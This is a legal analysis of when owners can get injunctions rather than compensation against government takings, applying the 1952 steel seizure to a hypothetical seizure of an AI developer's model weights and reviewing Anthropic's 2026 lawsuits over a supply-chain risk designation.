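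In 2025 the government won several cases with an argument about jurisdiction that, like the one Truman's lawyers made, would leave plaintiffs to seek money instead of an injunction. The Administrative Procedure Act lets people ask a district court to set aside unlawful decisions by federal agencies, but not to award money damages or any relief that another statute implicitly forbids. The government argued that the Tucker Act forbids a district court to enforce a contract with the United States, because Congress sent contract claims to the Court of Federal Claims. An appeals court had earlier set aside an injunction in a dispute over federal logging contracts for this reason, as the Supreme Court noted in *Block v. North Side Lumber* (1985).

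The Trump administration used the argument to defend its cancellation of federal grants. In *Department of Education v. California*, on 4 April 2025, the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend an order requiring the government to keep paying about $65 million in teacher-training grants. The majority thought the trial judge had probably enforced a contractual obligation to pay money, which was a matter for the Court of Federal Claims. It added that the states that had sued could recover the money later if they won and had said they could keep their programmes running in the meantime, whereas the government was unlikely to recover anything it paid.

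The Court divided jurisdiction more finely on 21 August, in *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association*. The institutes had cancelled research grants, worth about $783 million by the government's estimate, under new policies against subjects such as diversity and gender identity. A trial judge had set aside the policies and the cancellations. Four justices would have left his whole judgment in force, and four would have suspended all of it, so Justice Barrett cast the deciding vote on each part. She thought the district court could probably review the policies, but that researchers who wanted their grants back had to go to the Court of Federal Claims.

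Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson objected that no court could now give the researchers everything they had won. They would have to go to the district court to have the policy set aside and to the Court of Federal Claims to recover the money. Justice Barrett accepted that some plaintiffs would need two lawsuits, and attributed this to how Congress has divided jurisdiction over claims against the government.

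A nineteenth-century statute strengthens the objection by preventing the Court of Federal Claims from hearing a claim while the plaintiff has another suit pending elsewhere on substantially the same facts. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that this applies even if the plaintiff seeks different relief in each suit. A plaintiff may therefore have to finish the suit over legality before starting the one for money, while the six-year limit for filing the second suit runs.

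Lower courts have since looked at what each plaintiff is really asking for. In September 2025 a federal judge in Boston ruled that she could decide whether cancelling Harvard's research grants violated the First Amendment, but not whether the cancellations were arbitrary, a question she left to the Court of Federal Claims. In January 2026 the federal appeals court in Boston upheld a ruling against a cap on the overhead costs that the National Institutes of Health would pay. It held that the district court could hear the case because the plaintiffs were challenging a rule for all grants, not claiming payment under particular ones.

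None of this should require a company in the steelmakers' position to sue in the Court of Federal Claims. The grant recipients wanted the government to keep paying them under agreements it had signed, whereas the steel companies had no agreement with Sawyer and wanted their mills back. The two Supreme Court orders were also emergency rulings on short briefs, and neither concerned a taking. They still matter to owners who have contracts with the government, because a dispute over the seizure of their property may become entangled with a dispute over the contract. In the teacher-training case, the majority also accepted, for the purposes of a temporary order, that plaintiffs could wait to recover their money in another court, an argument Black had rejected in 1952.

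### Deciding in advance whether the government must pay

Some of these difficulties arise because owners usually learn whether they have a right to compensation only after the government has taken the property. Thomas Merrill's *Anticipatory Remedies for Takings* (2015), which the Supreme Court cited in *Knick* among the criticisms of its 1985 precedent, describes two inconsistent lines of decisions. In some cases the justices refuse to rule in advance because the owner can claim compensation later, while in others they rule in advance anyway, often without explaining why the first line does not apply. Merrill, a property scholar, preferred the second approach, provided courts remember that the Fifth Amendment gives owners a right to payment, not a right to prevent every taking.

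A declaration of this kind would have been useful in April 1952, because a court could have settled at once whether the United States would owe compensation. If it would, the companies would have lost their best argument that the remedy at law was inadequate. If not, the government could no longer have argued that the companies should rely on a later suit. Either way, the court would still have had to consider Sawyer's authority.

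As of 2026, the two remedies are available roughly as follows. "Possible" means the owner must still satisfy the test in *Winter*.

| Type of government act | Compensation available? | Injunction available? |
|---|---|---|
| Taking authorized by a valid statute | Yes | Normally no |
| Taking by officials who misread a statute in good faith | Probably, under *Darby* | Possible, if the owner challenges its legality |
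| Taking that Congress has prohibited | Probably not | Possible |
| Taking under a President's claimed inherent power, with no statute | Doubtful | Possible, as in the steel case |
| Cancellation of a grant or contract | Not usually as a taking, but the recipient can sue for breach of contract | Not normally to restore payments, but possible against a general policy |

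## Compensation for seized model weights

Suppose a President declares an emergency and orders the Secretary of Commerce to take possession of an American AI developer for 60 days. The Secretary leaves the managers in place, as Sawyer did, and they keep selling access to the company's models. But he also has them copy the model weights to government computers. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. The President's order does not provide for payment. The company asks a district court for an injunction, and the government's lawyers reply, as Truman's did, that the company can sue for compensation.

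*Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of the leading AI developers as a national security matter, not a private business decision. A President could accept that argument without seizing anything, but he could also cite the same concern in an order seizing model weights.

Everyone could see when Sawyer left the steel mills, but a company whose model weights were seized cannot check whether an official who deleted one copy kept another. Compensation is therefore harder to defend as a substitute for an injunction than it was in 1952. The company would also first have to find out whether it could get compensation at all.

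### The seizure statutes that remain

A compensation suit would be most likely to succeed if Congress had authorized the taking. Truman's lawyers based the seizure on the President's own powers and admitted that he had not met the conditions of any seizure statute. But to show that the steel companies could get compensation, they cited section 18 of the Selective Service Act of 1948 and section 201 of the Defense Production Act of 1950. Only section 18 is still in force.

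Section 18 is now section 3816, *Utilization of industry*, in title 50 of the U.S. Code. It allows the President to order "articles or materials" that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces, or for the Atomic Energy Commission, which no longer exists. If a company does not fill the order, the President may seize and operate its "plant, mine, or other facility", and the United States must pay fair and just compensation as rental.

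Under a condition Congress added in 1973, before placing an order worth more than $25 million the President must notify the armed services committees and wait through 60 days of continuous session, during which either house can disapprove. Longer recesses do not count towards the 60 days, so the wait could outlast the whole seizure in this example. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that a single house cannot veto executive action, but it does not follow that the President could skip the notice and the wait.

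A President who wanted to act quickly could place an order below $25 million and seize the company if it refused. An order of $25 million is very small for a leading developer. Fortune (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had revenue of $17 billion in that quarter. At that rate, it took in $25 million in a little over three hours.

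The wording of section 3816 also fits an AI developer badly. A disk holding the weights might be an "article", but access to a model over the internet looks more like a service. The section covers only a facility "of such person", meaning the company that received the order, and developers often run their models in data centres that belong to other companies. Permission to occupy and run a factory also does not obviously include permission to copy its secrets and take them away. The government could answer that nobody can operate an AI developer without using the weights, which is a fair argument for running the models where they are but a weaker one for moving copies to government computers.

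A second statute, the U.S. Code's *Industrial mobilization*, has no dollar limit or waiting period. It covers any plant that is equipped to make arms, ammunition or "necessary supplies for the armed forces", or that the government could readily convert to make them. If the armed forces depended on a model, their lawyers could plausibly call it a necessary supply. Here too, the company must first refuse an order, and the owner gets a fair and just rental. But the President can use this power only "in time of war or when war is imminent".

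The Defense Production Act no longer helps much. According to Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog, Congress let the title containing the power to requisition property expire in 1953. That title included section 201. The most useful part left is Title I. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) explains that it lets the President require companies to accept defence contracts and give them priority. A developer that filled such an order would have a contract and a price, so it would not need to claim a taking.

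Title I of the Defense Production Act also lets the President "allocate" materials, services and facilities, and a government lawyer might argue that this covers an order to hand over weights. The argument is weak because Congress put allocation and requisition in separate titles in 1950 and later let only the requisition power lapse.

Even Title I is temporary. It lapsed in October and November 2025, and in September 2026 Congress extended the act only from 30 September to 11 December. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists four provisions that do not expire, on matters such as voluntary agreements among companies and foreign investment. None of them lets the President requisition an American company's property.

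Congress has written other seizure powers for particular kinds of property. The U.S. Code's *Temporary use by Government of project works for national safety* (2015) lets the President take over a federally licensed power project when the safety of the United States demands it. Section 606 of the Communications Act lets him take control of radio stations in a national emergency, and of facilities for wire communication in a war or threat of war. None of these laws mentions AI developers, and a court would have to read the wire communication provision very broadly to cover model weights stored in a data centre, even though data centres send a great deal of information over wires.

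The company's chance of compensation therefore depends heavily on which law the President invokes:

| Authority claimed | Main difficulty | Compensation for the copied weights |
|---|---|---|
| 50 U.S.C. 3816 | The company must first fail to fill a military order, and the section does not mention copying | Probable if officials met the conditions or misread them in good faith |
| 10 U.S.C. 4882 (*Industrial mobilization*) | War must be under way or imminent, and the company must first refuse an order | Probable on the same terms |
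| Defense Production Act, Title I | It provides for contracts, not seizures | Arguable, but weakened by the lapse of the requisition power |
| Communications Act, section 606 | Weights are not a radio station or a wire facility | Arguable |
| Inherent presidential power alone | No act of Congress | Doubtful, as in 1952 |

The "probable" in the table is based on *Darby*, the eviction case, in which the Federal Circuit let the landlords' claim for compensation proceed while assuming that officials had exceeded their statutory authority. *Darby* would not make the seizure lawful. If the President skipped the military order and took the weights directly from the company's computers, the company might have both a good claim for compensation and a good argument for an injunction.

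### Trade secrets as property

An owner can claim compensation only if the government has taken property, and copying a file may not count as taking property. The nearest precedent is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), which concerned information a company had given the government.

Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data about its pesticides. It had to submit such data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to register a product, and it guarded the data closely because competitors could use them. In 1978 Congress let the agency use one company's data when considering another's application and publish much of the safety data, even if they revealed trade secrets. A trial judge found these provisions unconstitutional and permanently enjoined the agency from carrying them out.

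The government's lawyer said at oral argument that the data were not property, according to the U.S. Supreme Court transcript. The justices disagreed and held that the Fifth Amendment protects a trade secret, even though it is intangible, if state law treats it as property.

Whether the agency had taken Monsanto's property depended on when the company submitted the data. Between October 1972 and September 1978, the law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality for data that a company marked as trade secrets, so Monsanto could reasonably have relied on that guarantee. It had no such guarantee before then. After September 1978, it knew the new rules and submitted its data anyway, in exchange for permission to sell pesticides.

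Monsanto still lost its injunction, because the Supreme Court held that the company could sue for compensation under the Tucker Act if the agency took any of the data.

Weights fit the ordinary definition of a trade secret well if the developer keeps them on secure computers and they are valuable because rivals do not have them. Weights that the developer has published do not qualify. According to Lawfare, trade-secret law is often the only legal protection AI companies have for their intellectual property, but few businesses of any kind have claimed that a regulation took a trade secret.

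xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to challenge a California law that requires developers to publish a summary of their training data. The Institute for Law & AI describes two claims in the suit, that the state is appropriating xAI's trade secrets outright and that it is regulating them so heavily that they lose much of their value. The dispute does not involve a seizure, but one can infer from it that an official who copies model weights comes much closer to outright appropriation than a state that requires a summary of training data.

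The company in the hypothetical would also have a simpler case than Monsanto. The Court examined Monsanto's expectations because the agency's action fell short of acquiring or destroying its property. Here the government would have acquired the files by order and given the company no licence or other benefit in return.

The government's best reply is that the company still has its weights. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that the government must pay for personal property it takes, as it must for land, but the growers in that case no longer had their raisins. *Monsanto* supports both sides on this point. The Court explained that the right to exclude others is central to a trade secret, and that the owner loses his property when others may use the information. It also explained that a trade secret's value lies in the advantage it gives over competitors.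 If the Secretary used the weights for government work and showed them to no competitor, he would have violated the company's right to exclude him but perhaps left its advantage intact.

A promise like the one Truman's lawyers made in 1952 would not guarantee meaningful compensation for copied weights. They promised only not to use Sawyer's lack of authority to defeat a compensation suit. A government lawyer who made the same promise about the Secretary could still argue in the Court of Federal Claims that copying the weights took nothing, or took something worth very little.

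### Patents, copyrights and section 1498

For some kinds of intellectual property, Congress has explicitly decided that the owner can get money from the government but not an injunction. In *Schillinger v. United States* (1894), a contractor had laid concrete pavement at the Capitol by a patented method without the patent owner's permission. The Supreme Court treated this as a tort, so the owner could not sue the United States in the Court of Claims. Congress responded in 1910 by letting patent owners sue there, and in 1960 it gave copyright owners a similar right.

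The law is now section 1498 of title 28. If the government uses a patented invention without a licence or infringes a copyright, the owner can sue the United States for "reasonable and entire compensation" in the Court of Federal Claims, but cannot get an injunction against the use. The owner does not have to show that an act of Congress authorized the use, and so avoids the dispute over authorization that *Hooe* created for owners of buildings.

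Section 1498 would cover part of what the Secretary took. The developer's engineers wrote its software, so copyright protects the code, and some of its methods may be patented. The company would have to accept money for those instead of an injunction. But the section does not mention trade secrets, although Congress has extended it to plant varieties, computer chip layouts and boat hull designs. It would apply to the weights only if copyright protected them, which is doubtful because a training process, not a person, produces the numbers.

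If a court decided that copyright protected the weights, the company could no longer seek an injunction against the government for copyright infringement. It would therefore be better off, when seeking an injunction, with the weaker form of protection. Even with copyright, it could still argue that nobody had authorized the Secretary to enter its premises or take its secrets, because section 1498 does not cover those complaints.

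### The government's case for compensation

The government could first point out that the company's engineers would still have the weights and its customers could still use the models. The steel companies in 1952 faced a wage increase that they might never reverse, but this company might end the 60 days with the same products, prices and contracts, and a claim for money.

*Monsanto* would also support the government's argument. The trial judge in that case had stopped an agency from publishing trade secrets. Publication would have destroyed them, but the Supreme Court still said that compensation was enough. If the seizure of the weights was lawful, the Fifth Amendment would guarantee the company payment, but the company could not get an injunction just because secrecy is hard to restore.

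The lawyers would then have to show that a court could set a price, and they would cite the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949). The arrangements in that case were close to the hypothetical. When the army took over the laundry, it kept most of the 180 employees, and one of the three brothers who owned the business stayed on as operating manager. A jury awarded the company $70,000 a year in rent and $45,776.03 for damage to the plant beyond ordinary wear and tear.

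The Court approved both awards. It held that for a temporary taking, the government owes the rent the owner could probably have obtained from a willing tenant. Justice Frankfurter admitted that this was a guess, "as well informed as possible", about a deal that was never made. When people seldom buy and sell a kind of property, a court can use other evidence, including what the property is worth to its owner.

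There is plenty of evidence about what AI developers' models and businesses are worth. Developers sell access to their models by the word or by the month, and some let cloud companies run the models in their own data centres in return for a share of the revenue. Investors price a developer's whole business when they buy its shares. A judge could use the cloud contracts to estimate what a careful customer would pay to hold a copy of the weights for 60 days.

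Some of this evidence would embarrass the company. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year's use of their models for $1. The government's lawyers would certainly mention these offers, but a court should treat them as weak evidence because they were promotional prices for access, not for the weights.

They might also borrow an argument from Senator Bernie Sanders, who proposed in 2026 that the largest AI companies hand over half their stock to the public. Sanders said the companies had built their models from the work of millions of people without permission or payment (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). Ilya Somin, a law professor, replied there that taking the stock without payment would violate the Fifth Amendment. The Cato Institute (2026) repeats his point that calling the transfer a tax would not solve the problem.

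Neither man was discussing a seizure for which the government offers to pay. In a compensation suit, Sanders's complaint would mainly affect how much the government owed. Under *Kimball*, a court may not reduce an award because the owner behaved badly, but buyers would pay less for a model if they expected writers and artists to sue them over it.

### What money would not replace

The company would first answer that in *Monsanto*, Congress had weighed secrecy against public information about pesticides and chosen to let the agency disclose the data. If no statute authorized the Secretary to copy the weights, the rule against injunctions would not apply, and the company could argue that money was inadequate for the reasons the steel companies gave.

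An AI developer would have better evidence than the steel companies had in 1952. The companies' officers swore that Sawyer's agents might reveal trade secrets, but they named no secret and no likely recipient. An AI developer could identify the files, show how it guards them, and describe exactly how the Secretary would copy them. A competitor who obtained the weights could also run the model the same day if it had the computers, whereas a steel company's methods were spread across its plants and its workers' experience.

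Government computers are not always safe. In 2016 and 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the National Security Agency, whose job includes protecting government secrets. Criminal law forbids federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authority, but that does not stop a foreign intelligence service. The Supreme Court said in *Monsanto* that this law did not guarantee confidentiality to companies that submitted data. The government could reply that its security might be better than the developer's, but a second set of copies would still give a thief another place to steal from.

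Under *Winter*, however, the company must show that irreparable harm is likely, and most secrets probably do not leak in 60 days. If the harm it claims is a leak, the company may lose its motion for the same reason that the steel companies' trade-secret argument was weak. A better argument is that the company will be harmed by losing control over who has the weights, which is certain to happen as soon as the Secretary copies them. Whether this harm is irreparable is the hardest question in the hypothetical. *Monsanto* supports the company to the extent that it treats the right to exclude others as the heart of a trade secret, but a judge might reasonably want evidence that losing control would harm the company in practice.

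The company could also seek an injunction on free-speech grounds, since courts usually treat the loss of First Amendment rights as irreparable. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. They were considering laws that restrict AI development, but if they are right, the company could not easily base a free-speech claim on the copying of its weights.

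The company's lead over its rivals would be difficult to price. A developer may be only a few months ahead, and it earns a good part of its revenue from customers who want the best model available. Investors pay more for shares in a company that is ahead, so the government would argue that the lead has a market value. But nobody sells the lead separately, and the share price also moves with interest rates, lawsuits and news about competitors. A fall after the seizure would therefore not show how much the copying had cost the company.

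*Kimball* would also limit what the company could recover. The Court refused to measure compensation for a temporary taking by the difference between the property's market value at the start and at the end. It allowed payment for the laundry's lost customers, but no more than the temporary control of that business was worth. A company that lost its lead for good during a 60-day seizure would want much more, so it would have to argue that the government had permanently taken the secret. The company also could not claim a share of what the government gained from the weights, because Frankfurter ruled out the taker's gain as a measure.

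If a thief stole the weights from the government, the compensation suit might not cover the loss. The government owes compensation for what it takes, and courts usually treat damage as a taking only if the government intended it or if it was the direct or probable result of what officials did. A theft by someone else looks more like the result of negligence. The company would then have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Besides the exception for carrying out regulations, which defeated the government's suggestion in 1952, the Act has an exception for officials' policy choices, which might well cover choices about how to protect a computer system.

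The company could use *Kimball* to get around this problem. The Court awarded compensation for damaged machinery, reasoning that an ordinary tenant would have to pay for such damage even though nobody could have fixed the amount in advance. A company could argue that losing the weights is the same kind of damage, since anyone who borrows a trade secret would normally agree to pay if he let it escape. This is a reasonable extension of the case, but in *Kimball* the army damaged the laundry's machines by using them.

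### A 60-day seizure in figures

The example below uses Anthropic to illustrate the amounts involved. The seizure is hypothetical, and all the percentages are invented. Anthropic's reported revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $185 million a day, and its operating loss was $567 million. The estimated losses from a leak are based on the assumptions that revenue would otherwise have stayed at the third-quarter rate and that each dollar of lost sales costs the company 50 cents, because it saves the computing it would have used to serve the customer.

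| Basis of the estimate | Amount |
|---|---:|
| **Rent for 60 days** | |
| All the company's revenue | $11.1 billion |
| Its operating profit | None (a loss of about $370 million) |
| A licence fee of 10 per cent of revenue | $1.1 billion |
| **Loss if the weights leak** | |
| 5 per cent of sales for six months | $0.8 billion |
| 20 per cent of sales for one year | $6.7 billion |
| 40 per cent of sales for two years | $27 billion |

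The first figure is too high, because a tenant who received all the revenue would also have to pay for the staff and computers, and in the hypothetical the company still collects the revenue itself. The second figure is based on profits, which are a poor guide to the value of a fast-growing company. A tenant who looked only at the current quarter would offer nothing for one of the most valuable businesses in the country. A licence fee comes closest to what the Secretary has taken, which is a copy of the weights while the company keeps its own. But the 10 per cent is a guess, and doubling it would double the award.

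The estimate also depends on which quarter is used. Revenue had grown by about 47 per cent since the second quarter, so a calculation based on that quarter would put 60 days' revenue at about $7.6 billion instead of $11.1 billion. A short seizure may also justify a higher rate than a long one. In *United States v. General Motors* (1945), the army had taken part of a warehouse for about a year, and General Motors had to clear out its property and dismantle its storage bins. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the long-term rent for an empty building was not a fair measure of what a tenant would charge to move out for a short time.

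Judges settle disagreements like these in ordinary valuation cases. The losses from a leak are different, because the highest estimate is more than 30 times the lowest and the company's accounts would not show which was right. The losses depend on who got the weights, how soon rivals would have caught up anyway, and how quickly the company could release a better model.

A court could include the risk of a leak in the licence fee. Suppose everyone agreed there was a 1 in 20 chance of the middle loss, $6.7 billion. A careful owner would want about $340 million for that risk, which would raise the fee from $1.1 billion to about $1.4 billion. This follows *Kimball* closely, since it bases the fee on what a willing owner would have charged. But if the weights did leak, the company would have received only $340 million towards its $6.7 billion loss. An investor who owned 20 such companies could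 accept that bargain, but a single company might not survive the leak.

Alternatively, the court could wait and make the government pay only after a leak, but the company would then have to prove the leak. If somebody published the weights, an engineer could show that the files matched. If a rival or a foreign government used them in secret, the company might see only that a competitor had improved unusually fast, which could also result from good research or from staff who had changed jobs. Because the company had kept its own copy, the government could always suggest that the leak came from that copy.

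The two sides could reduce that last problem by making tiny changes to the numbers in the government's copy, so that a stolen file would show where it came from, though a thief might be able to hide the changes by training the model further. The government's lawyers could also promise to pay for any leak unless they proved that the company was at fault. But an official generally cannot commit the Treasury to an unlimited future payment without permission from Congress, a limit that developed from the one that defeated the basement's owners in *Hooe*. A President who seized the company without a statute would therefore probably need one to make this promise.

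## Harm to research teams and the national security argument

The Secretary could run the company's current model with a copy of the weights, but he would still need researchers to build the next one. Even if he occupied their offices and controlled their computers, any of them could resign on the first day and join a competitor.

### The legal position of researchers

The Thirteenth Amendment, which ended slavery in 1865, also forbids "involuntary servitude" except as a punishment for crime. In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the Supreme Court used it to strike down a state law that let a jury convict a farm worker of fraud simply because he took an advance on his wages and then quit. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the Court described the right to change employers as the worker's general defence against bad pay and conditions. A researcher who breaks a contract may owe her employer money,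 but no court will order her to keep working.

Congress respected this limit in the Taft-Hartley Act, which lets a court postpone a strike but not make an individual employee work without his consent. The main exception is military conscription, which needs a statute. In May 1946 Truman asked Congress for power to draft railway strikers into the army, and the Senate refused. The President's general power to draft people expired in 1973, so a President today could not draft the researchers to make them work.

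A Secretary who takes over the company therefore gets, at most, the rights the company had over its staff. He could assign work, set pay and sue a researcher who left with secret files, but he could not stop her from using her general skills elsewhere. In California, where several leading developers have their headquarters, courts generally refuse to enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

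Sawyer depended on workers too, and their threat to stop work led to the seizure. But the steelworkers wanted to go back to the same mills on better terms, and few could avoid government control by changing employers, because the government had seized most of the industry. The mills also kept most of their value whoever ran them, because the furnaces stayed in place and a new crew could learn to operate them. In the hypothetical, the government has seized only one developer, and its rivals are free to hire its researchers.

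### Departures and pay in 2025 and 2026

Those rivals would pay a great deal. In June 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though a Meta executive disputed that such offers were common. The New York Times reported that summer that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, had turned down about $125 million over four years from Meta and then accepted about $250 million. In July Google agreed to pay about $2.4 billion to license the technology of Windsurf, a coding company, and to hire its chief executive and part of its research team. In January 2026 Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, two co-founders of Thinking Machines Lab, returned to OpenAI less than a year after its public launch.

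A fight over who runs a developer can also unsettle its whole staff at once. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and the board took him back within days. The episode shows how quickly a research staff can organise, but it is only modest evidence of what would happen after a seizure, because the employees never had to carry out their threat and Microsoft had offered to hire them all.

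The government's lawyers could use the same figures to argue that money is enough, since a court could price researchers if Meta can price one and Google can price a team. Tax law also lists a "workforce in place" among the assets whose cost a buyer can write off after buying a business. But Deitke's pay shows what a new employer would give him, not what an old employer would lose when he left. Much of a team's value comes from its members knowing how to work together on a particular model, and the company would lose that even if it hired equally talented replacements.

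### Whether the government would owe anything for departures

A court might accept that departures had cost the company billions and still award nothing for them. In *Omnia Commercial Co. v. United States* (1923), a company had a contract to buy steel plate below the market price. During the First World War the government requisitioned the steelmaker's entire output of plate, which made the contract worthless. The Supreme Court held that the government had taken the steel but not the contract, so it owed Omnia nothing. A government lawyer would argue that the Secretary had likewise taken only files and offices, and that the researchers had chosen to leave.

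*Kimball Laundry* is more helpful to the company. The Court allowed a claim for the customers the laundry lost because the army had taken over the whole business, even though the laundry did not own its customers any more than a developer owns its researchers. A judge could likewise include the value of an intact research team in the rent if the Secretary ran the whole company. But if he only copied the weights, *Omnia* would probably defeat a separate claim for researchers who left.

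The company would also have to prove that the seizure caused the departures. Suppose that it has 1,000 researchers and that 15 per cent leave in a normal year, or about 25 every 60 days. If 80 left during a 60-day seizure, a court could attribute roughly 55 departures to it, but could not tell which 55. That matters because losing the head of an important project might cost more than losing all the others. The company could cite the high turnover of 2025 and 2026 to show that its staff could leave, but the government could cite it to argue that they would have left anyway.

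As with the wage order in 1952, stalled research would almost certainly cause harm, but no one could know how much. A judge could add up what the company spent on salaries and computing while work stopped, but could not know what the researchers would have discovered.

The company would need better evidence than an executive's prediction to get an injunction before anyone left, because *Winter* requires irreparable harm to be likely. Sworn statements from senior researchers who intended to accept offers from rivals would be much more persuasive. The government would object that the staff were creating the harm by threatening to quit. A judge could reasonably doubt that all of them meant it, but should not discount a departure merely because the researcher could have stayed, since researchers have a right to leave and are not the ones asking for the injunction.

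The company might also lose control over how its staff train the model and which requests the model refuses. It could restore the model after 60 days from an untouched copy of the weights, but it could not undo what the government had done with an altered version, and customers and staff might no longer trust its safety rules. Anthropic made a similar point in 2026, when it said that giving up its own restrictions would "undercut" its "core identity", a harm with no market price. The government could answer, as it did when the steel companies objected to the union shop, that a business has no legal right to promote a philosophy.

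### Anthropic's lawsuits over the supply-chain designation

No American court has ruled on the seizure of an AI developer. The nearest dispute began in late 2025, when the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its Claude models. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) describes a meeting on 24 February at which Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the restrictions.

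Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. On 3 March Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two statutes. Congress requires challenges under one of them to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, so on 9 March Anthropic filed two suits, one there and one in a federal district court in California.

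A designation is almost the opposite of a seizure. The government was refusing to buy Anthropic's product and keeping it out of military contracts. It did not take the model weights, install managers or give orders to the company's researchers. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act was closer to a seizure, but he did not carry it out. The lawsuits are still useful because judges had to weigh an AI developer's losses against a claim of military need, and they reached different results.

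In California, Anthropic presented evidence that three government contractors had ended their contracts with it and that three deals together worth more than $180 million had collapsed. Its chief financial officer estimated that it could lose hundreds of millions to several billion dollars of revenue in 2026. The government suggested that the company could recover its losses by suing for breach of contract in the Court of Federal Claims, much as Truman's lawyers had directed the steel companies to the Court of Claims.

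Judge Rita Lin rejected this suggestion because Anthropic was challenging a blacklist rather than seeking to enforce a contract, and the Court of Federal Claims could not hear that challenge. On 26 March she granted a preliminary injunction. She found that the government had probably punished Anthropic for criticising it in the press, and treated Anthropic's loss of constitutional rights, reputational damage and unrecoverable revenue as irreparable harm. The government argued that a hostile owner might sabotage a model used in national security systems. Lin answered that the injunction did not require the Department to use Claude. She set a bond of $100, as Pine had.

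The D.C. Circuit weighed the harms differently. On 8 April 2026, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, three judges refused to suspend the designation under the other statute. They agreed that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it had no way to recover its losses if it won. But they thought its interests were mainly financial, and noted that it had not shown that the government's actions had chilled its speech during the case. They weighed this "relatively contained" risk to one company against the burden of making the military prolong its dealings with an unwanted supplier during an active conflict.

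The judges did this without deciding whether the designation was probably lawful. They called the legal questions "novel and difficult" and declined to "broach the merits at this time". Truman's lawyers had wanted the courts to treat the steel seizure the same way. But the D.C. Circuit did speed up the case, and later decided the questions it had put off.

In the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026), Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims and granted a permanent injunction. The government pointed out that Anthropic was still speaking freely and that its valuation had risen. Lin attributed both to the March injunction. She also observed that the government had obeyed that injunction for more than five months without identifying any harm from it. The lack of identified harm is useful evidence, but weaker than it looks, because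 the Department could still exclude Claude under the designation the D.C. Circuit had left in force.

Anthropic argued that Trump had no power to order every agency to stop using its products. Of the company's arguments, this one most resembled the steel companies' main claim. It failed because Lin held that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his constitutional authority. But she relied on the steel decision to reject the government's objection to relief, since her order would bind the agencies and not the President.

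On 25 September the D.C. Circuit voted two to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the exclusion of Claude under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Judge Katsas's majority opinion held that a supplier can be a risk without any bad motive, because the definition "turns on what Anthropic does". The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's views on AI regulation. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that the act covered deception and sabotage, not a contractor's open insistence on its terms.

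One designation remains in force, and a judge has set the other aside. The two final rulings can stand together because they concern different statutes, and the D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower one. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expected the full court to agree to rehear it. The government had appealed Lin's March injunction, but both sides asked to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

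### The government's case for waiting

If the government seized a model's weights, it could make a stronger public-interest argument than it made in California. Lin could say that her order burdened the Department little, because it remained free to choose another supplier. An order to return the weights would take away a model the government wanted to use. If soldiers were already relying on that model, a judge would find it hard to dismiss the risk to them.

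The April order also shows how much weight judges may give to military judgment. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it does "not lightly override" the Department on national security. In 1952 the same court let Sawyer keep the mills, partly because defence officials said steel production had to continue. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a risk even if it does not want to sabotage anything. A President could cite that risk to justify taking control of the model instead of buying access to it.

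The government might argue that its best evidence was classified. A judge can read secret documents privately, but the company's lawyers may be unable to answer them. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), the Supreme Court let the government withhold an Air Force accident report from the widows of three civilians killed in a bomber crash, and said that a judge need not always insist on reading such a document. But in *Reynolds* the government was withholding evidence that the plaintiffs wanted to use. If the government itself relies on secret evidence to keep somebody's property, it should at least have to show that evidence to the judge.

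The company would find it hardest to answer the argument that a rival state was about to steal the weights. If the Secretary had seized the company because its security was poor, an injunction might return the files to computers that foreign spies had already entered. Theft by a foreign government would be as irreversible as copying by the American one, so a judge who gives special importance to irreversible harm must consider both.

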